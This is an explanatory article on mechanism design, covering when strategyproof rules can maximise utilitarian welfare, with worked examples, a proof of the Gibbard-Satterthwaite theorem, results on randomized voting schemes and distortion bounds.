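# Strategyproofness and utilitarian welfare in mechanism design: when they are compatible and when impossibility theorems apply

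## What do strategyproofness and utilitarian welfare each require?

Mechanism design is the part of economics and game theory that studies how to choose rules for collective decisions when participants have private information about what they want. It covers voting systems, auctions, school admissions and bargaining procedures. The field grew out of a long debate over whether planned economies could do as well as markets. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that economic institutions serve to communicate knowledge scattered among many people. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz raised the question of incentives, asking why those people would report what they know truthfully. Many economists then took up the problem, as Myerson recounts in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007).

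Designers of such rules often want honest reporting to be in everyone's interest and the outcome to do the most good in total. Strategyproofness, the strictest version of the first aim, requires that no participant can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Utilitarian welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities, is one way to measure that total good. A rule that achieves one aim often fails at the other.

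A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports of their preferences into an outcome and, where money may change hands, payments. Participants are the people who report their preferences, such as voters, bidders, buyers or sellers. Options are the possible outcomes. A participant's utility from an option is a number for how good that option is for them. The domain is the set of preferences the designer assumes participants may have.

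### A park, a library or a pool

Ann, Ben and Cat must agree on one new building for their neighbourhood. Their utilities, on a scale from 0 to 10, are as follows.

| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Cat | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Total if Ann reports (10, 0, 0) | 12 | 9 | 10 |

The obvious mechanism is to have all three report their numbers, add them up and build the option with the highest total. If everyone reports honestly, the library wins. Now suppose Ann reports 10 for the park and 0 for everything else. The totals become 12, 9 and 10, the park wins, and Ann gets 9 instead of 5. Ben drops from 6 to 0 and Cat from 3 to 2, so the true total falls from 14 to 11. The highest total reliably identifies the best option only if the reports are honest, but choosing by that total gives Ann a reason to misreport.

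### Two standards of honesty

Write t for a participant's true preferences, t′ for any other report they might make, s for the reports of everyone else, f for the mechanism and u for the participant's utility. The mechanism is strategyproof if

u(f(t, s)) ≥ u(f(t′, s))

for every participant and every possible t, t′ and s. Economists also use the name "dominant-strategy incentive compatible" for this, and Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the field's sixty years, states the inequality in much this form. When it fails somewhere, the mechanism is open to manipulation. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, described the same thing for elections: a voter secures a preferred outcome by misrepresenting their preferences. The word carries no moral charge in this literature.

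Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, point out that a rule is not strategyproof if even one participant can gain slightly by lying under even one configuration of preferences. Ann's lie is therefore enough to show that the rule that adds up reports is not strategyproof. Cat can also profit by lying. If Ann and Ben are honest and Cat reports (0, 0, 10), the totals are 9, 11 and 14, and Cat gets her pool.

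Ann's best report now depends on what she expects Cat to report. If Cat reports honestly, Ann should exaggerate her value for the park, and she gets it only if she reports less than 3 for the library. If Cat exaggerates, Ann can't get the park and should try to get the library instead, which requires reporting more than 8 for it, so no single report works in both cases.

A weaker standard, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty be best on average. A mechanism meets it if the same inequality holds when each side is averaged over s, assuming that the other participants report honestly and that their preferences are drawn from a prior, the probability distribution that everyone takes as given. Every strategyproof mechanism meets this standard under any prior, but a mechanism can meet it under a particular prior without being strategyproof, as a small bargaining problem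 of Myerson's shows.

A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him. It is worth either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Both know their own value and regard the other's two values as equally likely. A mediator asks for the values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between them. A seller whose value is $0 then expects $30 from honesty and $45 from pretending that the value is $80, so the plan is not even Bayesian incentive compatible. Myerson repairs it as follows:

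- If the values are $0 and $100, both sides are eager and trade at $50.
- If only one side is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager side a margin of $20.
- If neither is eager, they do not trade.

The eager seller now expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying, and so gains nothing by lying. A seller who knew beforehand that the buyer was eager would still lie, expecting $66.67 instead of $50. The plan also depends on the prior. If the seller put the chance of an eager buyer at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the expected gain would be $40 from lying and $36.67 from honesty.

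### The revelation principle

Few real mechanisms ask people directly for their preferences. An auction, for example, collects bids, which may be lower than what the object is worth to the bidders. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to examine all such mechanisms one by one, because any equilibrium of any mechanism can be reproduced by a second mechanism that does ask for preferences. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. The second mechanism works out the move each participant would have made in that equilibrium and makes it for them in the original mechanism. Lying only causes it to make a move that the liar could have made in the original and had no reason to make, so honesty is an equilibrium and the outcome is the same. *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, includes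 an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best to bid half of what the object is worth to them. The honest version collects the full values, halves them and charges the winner twice the second-highest half, which is the second-highest value.

The revelation principle implies that if no honest mechanism can produce a given pattern of outcomes, no mechanism can produce it in equilibrium. An impossibility proof therefore needs to cover only honest mechanisms. The principle holds for both standards. An equilibrium in dominant strategies yields a strategyproof mechanism, and an equilibrium under a prior yields a Bayesian incentive compatible one. Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) several researchers independently extended it to the Bayesian case. Novikov matches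 the principle with the "fair play principle" that V. N. Burkov formulated in Moscow in 1969, in a school of control theory that had little contact with Western economics. As the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* mentions, a mechanism can have several equilibria. The principle guarantees that honesty is one of them, but participants may settle on another.

### What the sum of utilities presupposes

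A mechanism maximises utilitarian welfare if, for all preferences in the domain, it chooses an option with the highest total utility. Economists often use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. An option with the highest total utility is always Pareto-efficient, because a gain for one person at nobody's expense would raise the total further. But options with lower totals can be Pareto-efficient too. Each of the three buildings is somebody's favourite, so switching from it to another would hurt someone, and all three are therefore Pareto-efficient. That includes the park that Ann gets by lying, which has a total of 11 when 14 was possible.

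Utilitarian welfare distinguishes between the three buildings because it uses more information, including strength of preference. If Ann's utilities were (9, 1, 0), her ranking would be unchanged, but the totals would be 11, 10 and 10, so the park would be the utilitarian choice. Cardinal reports convey strength of preference as well as rankings. A mechanism that collects only rankings, known as ordinal reports, cannot distinguish the two cases.

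It also needs a unit that means the same for everybody. If we double all of Ann's numbers, to (18, 10, 0), the park beats the library by 20 to 19, although Ann's preferences haven't changed. Adding a constant to all her numbers raises every total equally, so the ranking stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this requirement "unit comparability": it must make sense to compare one person's gain with another's loss, but nobody has to know which of the two is better off to begin with. The same problem affects measures of how much welfare a system loses. In one game in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility changes the loss measured by the utilitarian sum, but not the loss measured by the product of utilities.

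Whether such a common unit exists has long been disputed. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, said that he would like to be a utilitarian but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?" Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, offer a partial answer. They look for a change in the state of the world, available in different doses, such that a dose of size t raises every participant's utility by exactly t. Money qualifies if an extra dollar adds the same amount to everyone's utility at every level of wealth. They prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons in such a unit, and otherwise follows conditions like Arrow's, must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities.

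Caradonna and Raines note that no such unit can exist for a group when no change would please everyone in it. Ann, Ben and Cat are in that position if the three buildings are the only options, because no switch between buildings, and no change in the odds of a lottery over them, would raise all three utilities. The example assumes that a point on the scale is worth the same to each of them. Money would supply a unit, but someone may be willing to pay more because they are richer, not because they would benefit more.

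### The case for honest reporting

Honesty helps produce a good outcome. In the example, the sum leads to the library only if the reported numbers are true. Azevedo and Budish list further advantages of strategyproof mechanisms. The outcome does not depend on what participants believe about one another. Participants don't have to find out what others want or how they will play, as Ann would need to do with Cat. Policy makers can use the reports as reliable data. And people who lack the information or skill to game the rule do not lose out to those who have it.

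School choice provides evidence on this last point. Under the "Boston mechanism", schools give their seats first to the children who ranked them first, so a family that honestly ranks an oversubscribed school first risks losing its second choice as well. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, modelled a mix of sincere and strategic families and found that sincere students in effect lose priority to strategic ones. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, compared the Boston mechanism with a strategyproof alternative in large random markets where schools place students in only a few broad priority classes, and found that many sincere students did better under the Boston mechanism and many did worse.

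Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, goes further and argues that strategic voting is beneficial when results are judged by total utility. A change to the example supports his view. Suppose the three cast one vote each and Ann's vote breaks ties. Honest votes split three ways and the park wins, for a total of 11. If Cat votes for the library instead of the pool, the library wins, Cat gets 3 instead of 2, and the total rises to 14. Cat's misreport makes up for the voting rule's failure to count strength of preference, whereas Ann's lie distorted a rule that would otherwise have chosen the option with the greatest total. Lehtinen's argument thus weighs against treating strategyproofness as an end in itself, but it gives no assurance that lies will generally raise the total.

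### What decides whether the two can coexist

By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if participants may hold any preferences, dictatorship is the only strategyproof voting rule that always picks a single winner from three or more possible ones. If the designer can safely assume something about the shape of preferences, more strategyproof rules are available.

Whether the mechanism can charge people also matters. Ann paid nothing for exaggerating, but a charge for changing the decision would have made her weigh the park's value to her against the price.

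Some mechanisms must also let people decline to take part. The neighbourhood can build its library even if Ann objects, but Myerson's buyer and seller are free to walk away, so the mediator can never ask a buyer who values the object at $20 to pay more than that, or a seller who values it at $80 to accept less.

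## Why can no voting rule over three or more options be strategyproof without a dictator?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any voting rule that lets participants rank the options in any order and picks a single winner from their rankings without using chance. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed participant always gets their favourite among the options that can win. Only options that can win count towards the three, so a strategyproof rule that lists ten options need not be a dictatorship if only two of them can ever win. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, notes that the theorem holds whether or not ballots may contain ties.

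In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson thought it unlikely that any voting procedure could ensure that voters never gain by voting insincerely. According to *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on the theorem (Vlek, 2009), they proved something similar, but only for what they called majority games. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the conjecture in 1973. The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently. He circulated *The Existence of a Strategy Proof Voting Procedure* as a discussion paper in 1973 and published a journal article on the theorem in 1975.

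### What strategyproofness rules out

The proof below uses Ann, Ben and Cat and their three buildings, but it works for any number of people and options. Suppose two of Ann's possible ballots rank all the possible winners in the same order but lead to different winners while Ben's and Cat's ballots stay fixed. Both ballots rank the same one of those two winners higher, so Ann would always submit the ballot that leads to it, even if the other ballot was her true ranking. A strategyproof rule must therefore pick the same winner for both ballots. This means that how people rank options that can never win doesn't affect the result, so we can leave those options out. From here on, we assume that the park, the library and the pool can all win.

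A strategyproof rule must also be monotonic, meaning that a winner still wins after ballots change, as long as it still beats, on each ballot, every option it beat there before. Demuynck (2026) proves this one ballot at a time in the lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*. If the park wins, and Ann changes her ballot so that the park still beats everything it beat before, the proof shows that another option, such as the library, cannot win instead.

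- If Ann's old ballot put the library above the park, she would have gained by submitting the new ballot when the old one was true.
- If her old ballot put the park above the library, so does the new one. She would then gain by submitting the old ballot when the new one was true.

In either case someone would gain by lying, so neither the library nor the pool can win, and the park remains the winner. The same argument applies when Ben and then Cat change their ballots.

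Ordinary voting for a favourite fails this test. In the earlier example with one vote each, Cat made the library win instead of the park by changing her ballot from "pool, library, park" to "library, pool, park", although the park was last on both ballots.

The proof needs two consequences of monotonicity. The first is that an option wins if every voter ranks it first. The library, for example, wins for at least one set of ballots. If every voter then moves the library to first place and ranks the other options in any order, the library still wins, because it has not dropped below any option on any ballot.

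The library also can't win if everyone ranks the pool above it. If it did, we could move the pool to the top of every ballot without putting anything new above the library, so by monotonicity the library would still win. But the pool would then be everyone's favourite and would have to win, which is a contradiction.

### Finding the dictator

The rest of the proof moves one option up the ballots, one participant at a time, to find the person whose ballot changes the result. Eliaz (2004), in *Social aggregators*, traces this method to John Geanakoplos, who used it to simplify the proof of Arrow's related theorem, and to Philip Reny, who adapted it to prove both theorems.

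Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat all rank the park first, the pool second and the library third. The park wins because it is everyone's favourite. The library then moves up Ann's ballot one place at a time until it reaches the top, then up Ben's, and then up Cat's. While the library is still below the park on the ballot being changed, the park keeps winning because the change moves nothing above it. When the library passes the park on Ann's ballot, for example, the park or the library can win, but the pool cannot. If the pool won, Ann, who now ranks the library first, the park second and the pool third, could return to her previous ballot and get the park instead.

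By the end, the library is at the top of all three ballots and wins. So at some point, moving the library above the park on one person's ballot must change the winner. Suppose that person is Ben. The table shows the ballots just before this move (row 1), just after it (row 2), and after some further changes.

| Row | Ann | Ben | Cat | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | library, park, pool | park, library, pool | park, pool, library | park |
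| 2 | library, park, pool | library, park, pool | park, pool, library | library |
| 3 | library, pool, park | library, park, pool | pool, park, library | library |
| 4 | library, pool, park | park, library, pool | pool, park, library | park |
| 5 | pool, library, park | park, pool, library | pool, park, library | park |
| 6 | pool, library, park | park, pool, library | pool, library, park | park |

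The winners in rows 1 and 2 follow from the choice of Ben. The other four need an argument each.

In row 3, Ann and Cat each move the park down one place. The library stays first on Ann's ballot and last on Cat's, so by monotonicity it still wins.

**Row 4.** Ben puts the park back above the library. The pool can't win, because Ben could then submit his ballot from row 3 and get the library, which he prefers to the pool. The library can't win either, because it ranks above the same options on every ballot as it does in row 1. By monotonicity it would then have to win in row 1 too, but the park wins there. So the park wins in row 4.

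**Row 5.** Ann and Ben swap the library and the pool. The park beats the same options as before, so it still wins.

**Row 6.** Cat moves the park to the bottom of her ballot. The pool can't win, because then Cat would have gained by submitting this ballot in row 5, where she likes the pool best. The library can't win, because all three people prefer the pool to it. So the park wins, although Ann and Cat both rank it last.

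In any other set of ballots where Ben ranks the park first, the park is no lower on any ballot than it was in row 6, because there it was already at the bottom of Ann's and Cat's. By monotonicity, the park still wins, so Ben can secure it whatever Ann and Cat do.

The same argument, applied to the library and the pool instead of the park, shows that somebody can secure each of those too. That person must be Ben in both cases. If Cat could secure the pool, for example, the rule would have to choose both the park and the pool whenever Ben ranked the park first and Cat ranked the pool first. Ben can therefore secure any of the three options, which makes him the dictator.

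With more people, everyone whose ballot changes before the pivotal person's plays Ann's role, and everyone whose ballot changes later plays Cat's. Any additional options are ranked next to the pool on every ballot. Demuynck gives a different proof, following one by Arunava Sen from 2001. He proves the theorem for two people, then extends it to larger groups by treating two members as one person who casts two identical ballots.

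### The link to Arrow's theorem

Gibbard's own proof used Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that produce a complete group ranking instead of a single winner. Arrow required that if everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too, and that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets both conditions.

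Vlek outlines how Gibbard used Arrow's theorem. Given a strategyproof voting rule, he built a group ranking from it: the park ranks above the library if the park would win once everyone had moved those two options to the top of their ballots. He showed that this ranking satisfies Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, and that the same person is a dictator for the voting rule. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) gave a computer-checked proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's and discussed gaps he had found in published proofs.

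Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, warn against reading Arrow's theorem as a proof that groups can't aggregate their members' preferences. Rules that award points for each place on a ballot do aggregate them, and violate only the condition that the group's ranking of two options depend solely on how members rank those two. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem calls for similar care. It leaves many workable voting rules, though under each of them some participant can gain by lying for at least one set of ballots. How often such chances arise, and whether people notice them, are separate questions.

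### What happens without each condition

If the neighbourhood rules out the pool and takes a majority vote between the park and the library, nobody can gain by voting for the building they like less, and nobody is a dictator. With the original utilities, the library wins two votes to one and also has the higher total utility. If Ann's utilities were (9, 1, 0), the library would still win two to one, but the park would have the higher total. With two options, a rule can therefore be strategyproof without a dictator, but it can still fail to choose the option with the highest total utility.

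The proof begins with ballots that rank the library last, so it doesn't work if preferences are restricted in a way that rules those ballots out. Suppose the three buildings lie on a line, with the library in the middle, and everyone likes a building less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Then nobody ranks the library last. With such single-peaked preferences, choosing the median of the participants' favourites is strategyproof and makes nobody a dictator.

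A rule can use chance, drawing one of the three ballots from a hat and building that person's favourite. Ann's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she wants it to show her true favourite. The rule is therefore strategyproof, and no one is certain to get their way.

The theorem's requirement of a single winner is closely related to its ban on chance. A rule that can declare a tie falls outside the theorem, but somebody still has to decide what to build. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether people can manipulate such a rule until we know how it breaks ties. If it breaks them by lot, the full rule uses chance.

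### Why score ballots don't help

Asking voters for scores instead of rankings captures strength of preference, but it does not escape the theorem. Gibbard proved his result in 1973 for all game forms, his term for procedures without chance in which each participant picks from a set of strategies and their choices together determine the outcome. A strategy may be a ranking, a sheet of scores, a list of approved options, or a plan for several rounds of voting.

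A game form doesn't specify which strategy is honest for a given set of preferences, so Gibbard used a condition that doesn't refer to honesty. He called a game form straightforward if every participant, whatever their ranking of the outcomes, has a dominant strategy, meaning one that serves them at least as well as any other no matter what the other participants do. He proved that every straightforward game form with three or more possible outcomes has a dictator, a participant who can single-handedly bring about any of those outcomes.

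By the revelation principle, a straightforward game form yields a strategyproof voting rule, which collects rankings and plays a dominant strategy for each participant. This rule can reach every outcome that the game form can. Suppose some combination of strategies leads to the library, and everyone ranks the library first. If the participants switch one by one to their dominant strategies, no switch can leave the person making it worse off, so the outcome stays the library. If the game form has at least three possible outcomes, the voting rule therefore does too, and by the theorem for rankings, it has a dictator.

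There is a shorter argument for score ballots. Suppose Ann's utilities for the park, the library and the pool are either (9, 5, 0) or (9, 1, 0), and that, with the same ballots from Ben and Cat, a rule builds the library in one case and the park in the other. Ann prefers the park in both cases, so she always submits the scores that lead to the park. A strategyproof rule without chance must therefore choose the same option in both cases. It has to ignore strength of preference, which the utilitarian choice depends on. Such a rule uses only the voters' rankings, so with three or more possible winners it must have a dictator.

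### Voting combined with chance

In his 1977 paper Gibbard asked how much a designer can gain by allowing chance. He studied schemes in which participants submit rankings without ties and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. A scheme of this kind is strategyproof if nobody can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. He gave three examples:

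- Draw one ballot at random and choose its favourite. This is random dictatorship.
- Draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of those two methods to use.

In the neighbourhood example, random dictatorship gives each option a one-third chance. The library beats both the pool and the park in a majority vote, and the pool beats the park. Drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them therefore gives the library a two-thirds chance and the pool a one-third chance.

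Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme is a probability mixture, in fixed proportions, of schemes of two kinds. In a *unilateral* scheme, only one participant's ballot has any effect. A *duple* scheme can elect only one of two fixed options.

Strategyproofness limits how much a single ballot can change the outcome. Suppose Ann's ballot ranks the park first and the library second, and she swaps them. The swap may move probability between the park and the library, but it must not change the pool's probability. If it made the pool less likely, and Ann hated the pool but only slightly preferred the park to the library, she would gain by making the swap dishonestly. If it made the pool more likely, and Ann hated the pool but slightly preferred the library to the park, she would gain by dishonestly ranking the park first. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto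 Optimality*, used this argument for ballots that name only a favourite.

Suppose Cat rearranges her ballot but keeps the park and the library in the same order. Each swap of neighbours she makes involves at most one of those two, so it leaves the other's probability unchanged, whether or not Ann has made her swap. The amount of probability that Ann's swap moves can therefore depend only on Ann's own ballot and on how everyone else ranks the park against the library. Gibbard showed that this amount is the sum of a part that depends only on Ann's ballot and a part that depends only on how the group ranks the two options. Collecting the first parts gives the unilateral schemes, and collecting the second gives the duple schemes.

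Zeckhauser had concluded that only variants of random dictatorship could elicit honest rankings. Gibbard gave a counterexample, a majority vote between two randomly chosen options. But he considered his three examples unattractive and thought the theorem proved that nothing much better exists.

The result has one gap, which arises when ballots may contain ties. A dictator who is indifferent between two options can then leave the choice to a second person, whom Gibbard called the "prime henchman". This scheme is strategyproof but is not a mixture of the two kinds of scheme. Gibbard thought this offered little relief, because the scheme must still match such a mixture whenever nobody is indifferent.

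### What efficiency leaves

If a scheme draws a pair of options, it may draw the park and the library even when everyone likes the pool best. To avoid this, a scheme must give zero probability to any option when everyone prefers the same other option. Its outcomes are then always Pareto-efficient ex post, meaning after the draw.

With three or more options, only mixtures of dictatorships are both strategyproof and ex post efficient, a result that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. An efficient mixture can't include a duple scheme, which chooses between two fixed options, because everyone may prefer a third option to both. Now suppose a unilateral scheme counts only Ann's ballot, and she prefers the park to the library. If Ben and Cat agreed with her, efficiency would require the library to have zero probability. Their ballots have no effect, so its probability is zero even if they disagree.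 The same holds for every option except Ann's favourite, so Ann is a dictator within that part of the mixture.

The remaining schemes differ only in each participant's chance of being the dictator. If the scheme must also treat all participants alike, those chances are equal, so the only possible scheme is to draw a ballot at random.

This can still be a bad lottery to face. In an example of Zeckhauser's, two voters choose among A, B and C.

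| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Drawing a ballot gives A and C an equal chance, so both voters expect 0.5. Choosing B for certain would give both of them 0.9, so the lottery is Pareto-inefficient when judged by expected utility before the draw. Either outcome of the draw is still Pareto-efficient, since it is one voter's favourite. If both voters valued B at only 0.1, they would cast the same ballots as before, and the lottery would be efficient.

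Gibbard showed that giving participants unequal chances of being dictator doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one participant is dictator with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, and ranks the options A, B, C, while everyone else ranks them C, B, A. Each participant values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, so the lottery is worth p to the first participant and 1 − p to each of the others. If the first participant values B at slightly more than p and the others value it at slightly more than 1 − p, everyone would prefer B for certain. Among strategyproof schemes based on rankings, with three or more options, only an outright dictatorship is always Pareto-efficient ex ante.

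### Lotteries that respond to strength of preference

Once chance enters, a rule can respond to strength of preference and remain strategyproof. Zeckhauser constructed a scheme that does so for one person with three options. Set the person's utility at 1 for the best option and 0 for the worst, and let them report a number z for the one in between. The scheme then assigns these probabilities:

- best option: 0.6 − 0.05z²
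- middle option: 0.25 + 0.1z
- worst option: 0.15 − 0.1z + 0.05z²

If a person's true value for the middle option is y and they report z, their expected utility is 0.6 − 0.05z² + y(0.25 + 0.1z). Its slope in z is 0.1(y − z), so they do best by reporting truthfully, z = y. With several people, the scheme can give each control over an equal share of the probability.

To keep people honest, this rule always gives the worst option at least a 10% chance. Even a lone participant, who could simply have had their favourite, gets an expected utility of about 0.74 if they value the middle option at 0.5. Zeckhauser argued that the problem is general. As the reported value of the middle option rises, its probability has to rise by more than the best option's falls, or people could gain by understating that value. The extra probability can come only from the worst option, which must therefore have some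 to begin with. But with two people and three options, an efficient lottery normally gives at least one option no chance.

He concluded that no voting system that relies on self-interested ballots can guarantee an outcome that is both ex ante efficient and non-dictatorial, even if the ballots record strength of preference. He called his analysis "largely nonmathematical", and he used a special definition of dictatorship, under which one group gets what is best for it and everyone else gets the worst. Gibbard pointed out that neither result implies the other, since Gibbard's theorem covers only rankings but doesn't need that definition.

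In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland gave a sharper answer for ballots that report utilities. He required that an option win for certain if everyone likes it best. Zeckhauser's scheme fails this condition, since it never gives anyone's favourite more than a 60% chance. Hylland proved that with three or more options, the only strategyproof schemes that meet the condition are random dictatorships, so the reported strengths of preference do not affect the result.

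## How much welfare is lost when money cannot be used?

Strategyproof voting rules make little or no use of strength of preference, so they often miss the option with the highest total utility. Weakening the requirement to Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which honesty need only be best on average, does not eliminate this loss. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) proved in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* that, without payments, a rule is both Bayesian incentive compatible and ex ante Pareto-efficient only if it is a dictatorship.

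The theorem holds for two or more participants and two or more options. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the rule may depend on them and may use chance. The prior must spread its probability over all combinations of utilities, without concentrating it on particular ones, but can otherwise take any form, so people's preferences may be correlated.

### Why efficient rules reward exaggeration

Kikuchi and Koriyama first show that an efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Each rule gives a list of expected utilities, one per participant. A designer can choose between two rules at random, so any point between two achievable lists is also achievable, which makes the set of achievable lists convex. An efficient rule's list lies on the outer boundary of this set, so there are weights, one per participant and adding up to 1, under which no other achievable list has a higher weighted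 sum. The rule must then choose the option with the highest weighted total for practically every set of preferences, because otherwise switching to that option would raise the sum. The utilitarian rule gives everyone the same weight, and a dictatorship gives one person all the weight.

If the rule is not a dictatorship, at least two people have positive weight, so one of them, say Ann, has at most half of the total. She does best to report 1 for her favourite option and 0 for her least favourite, whatever their true values. Raising her favourite's score can only change the winner to her favourite, and lowering her last choice's score can only replace that option with a better one, so exaggerating never hurts her. It sometimes helps, because the others together have at least as much weight as she does. Their reports can nearly cancel hers, so there is always some chance that the contest is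 close enough for her exaggeration to decide it.

The limit of one half matters because a person with more weight may have no need to exaggerate. Someone with 90% of the weight who truthfully reports values of 0.9 and 0.1 for two options gets their preferred option whatever the others report.

Kikuchi and Koriyama note that earlier researchers had reached the same conclusion under narrower assumptions. Börgers and Postl (2009) considered two people who rank three options in opposite orders and whose utilities for the middle option are drawn independently from the same distribution. Ehlers and colleagues (2020) assumed that a person's beliefs about the others do not depend on that person's own preferences. A proof without these assumptions is useful because voters' preferences are often correlated.

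The theorem makes full efficiency impossible, but some rules come closer to it than others. Kim (2017) showed that a Bayesian incentive compatible rule can produce higher expected total welfare than any rule based on rankings alone.

### Majority rule with two options

Majority rule between two options is strategyproof, so by the theorem it can't be ex ante efficient. Suppose 51 people would each gain 1 unit of utility if their neighbourhood built a park instead of a library, and 49 would each gain 10 units if it built the library instead. The park wins by two votes and yields a total gain of 51, while the library would have yielded 490.

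The designer can't fix this by asking people how much they care. Suppose that people's preferences are independent. Everyone who prefers the park wants the highest possible chance of getting it, however much they care. If one report gave a better chance on average than another, all park supporters would submit it. An incentive compatible rule must therefore give mild and strong supporters the same average chance, so it can do no better than treat them all as if they cared to the average degree.

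The best rule is therefore a weighted majority vote, a result that Kikuchi and Koriyama credit to Azrieli and Kim (2014). If the designer knows in advance that library supporters tend to care ten times as much, each library vote should count ten times as much as a park vote. The park then needs more than ten elevenths of the votes to win. This rule is strategyproof, and in the example it picks the library. If the prior is symmetric across the two options and across participants, the weights are equal. Schmitz and Tröger (2012) showed that simple majority rule is then the best Bayesian incentive compatible rule if preferences are independent.

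Correlation between voters' preferences can change which rule is best. For example, narrow majorities may tend to have weak preferences. The designer would then want the minority to win close votes, but under such a rule a park supporter could help the park by voting against it. In the symmetric setting, Schmitz and Tröger found that the best strategyproof rule tosses a coin unless one option has a large enough share of the votes. With correlated preferences, some Bayesian incentive compatible rules can do better than simple majority.

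### The loss with three or more options

In the example with Ann, Ben and Cat, the three buildings have totals of 11, 14 and 10. Random dictatorship gives an expected total of 35/3, or about 11.7, while a majority vote between two randomly drawn options gives about 12.7.

Researchers compare rules by their distortion, which is the largest ratio, over all possible preferences, of the best possible total welfare to the total that the rule achieves. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible total. Random dictatorship has a ratio of 1.2 in the neighbourhood example, so its distortion is at least 1.2.

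Distortion is informative only if utilities have a common scale. Shah (2026) explains in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that rankings alone can't provide one. Researchers therefore usually assume that each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, or that they add up to 1.

*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) scales each person's utilities from 0 for their least favourite option to 1 for their favourite. With two options, everyone gains exactly 1 if their favourite wins, so majority rule always maximises total utility. With more options, strategyproof rules do much worse. Suppose there are m options and people split evenly among m − 1 favourites. Everyone ranks the remaining option second, with a utility of nearly 1, and values all the others at nearly 0. Random dictatorship never picks the shared second choice. It picks a favourite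 that only one person in m − 1 values, so it achieves only about 1/(m − 1) of the best total.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a strategyproof rule that does better when there are many options:

- With probability 3/4, choose an option at random.
- With probability 1/4, draw one ballot and choose at random among its top √m options.

The second part gives a widely shared second choice a real chance. The rule guarantees at least 0.37m^(−3/4) of the best total, so its distortion is at most about 2.7m^(3/4). Choosing an option at random guarantees 1/m, which is worse only when there are more than about 53 options. A proof using Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that, with enough participants, no strategyproof ranking rule can guarantee more than order m^(−2/3). The best possible distortion for such rules therefore grows at least as fast as m^(2/3) and no faster than m^(3/4).

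They obtained sharper figures for three options and many participants. Every rule in this table is strategyproof.

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best total | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Random option | 0.333 | 3 |
| Random dictatorship | about 0.5 | about 2 |
| Majority vote between two random options | about 0.5 | about 2 |
| Best rule that uses the ranking on one random ballot | 0.610 to 0.611 | about 1.64 |
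| Best ranking rule | 0.616 to 0.641 | 1.56 to 1.62 |
| Best rule that uses the scores on one random ballot | more than 0.660 | less than 1.52 |

The last row shows that using strength of preference can raise the guarantee even when honesty must always be best. The rule in that row mixes random dictatorship with a lottery whose probabilities depend on the score of the middle option, much as in Zeckhauser's scheme. Hylland's theorem doesn't exclude it, because the rule sometimes rejects an option that everybody likes best. But with three or more options, no strategyproof rule can guarantee 94% of the best total, even if it uses scores.

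If each person's utilities add up to 1 instead, rules that don't use chance have a distortion of order m², even if people can manipulate them, according to Shah. For example, the option with the most first-choice votes may be the favourite of only one person in m, and those people may be nearly indifferent, valuing each option at about 1/m. Almost everyone else may value the same other option at nearly 1/2.

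The best randomized rules that use only voters' rankings of m options have a distortion of order √m. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) discusses rules that award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot and choose each option with probability proportional to its points. These rules are strategyproof because each ballot controls an equal share of the probability, and an honest ranking puts the largest parts of that share on the options the voter likes best. The best of them have a distortion of order √(m log m), so requiring strategyproofness increases distortion by a factor of at most order √(log m).

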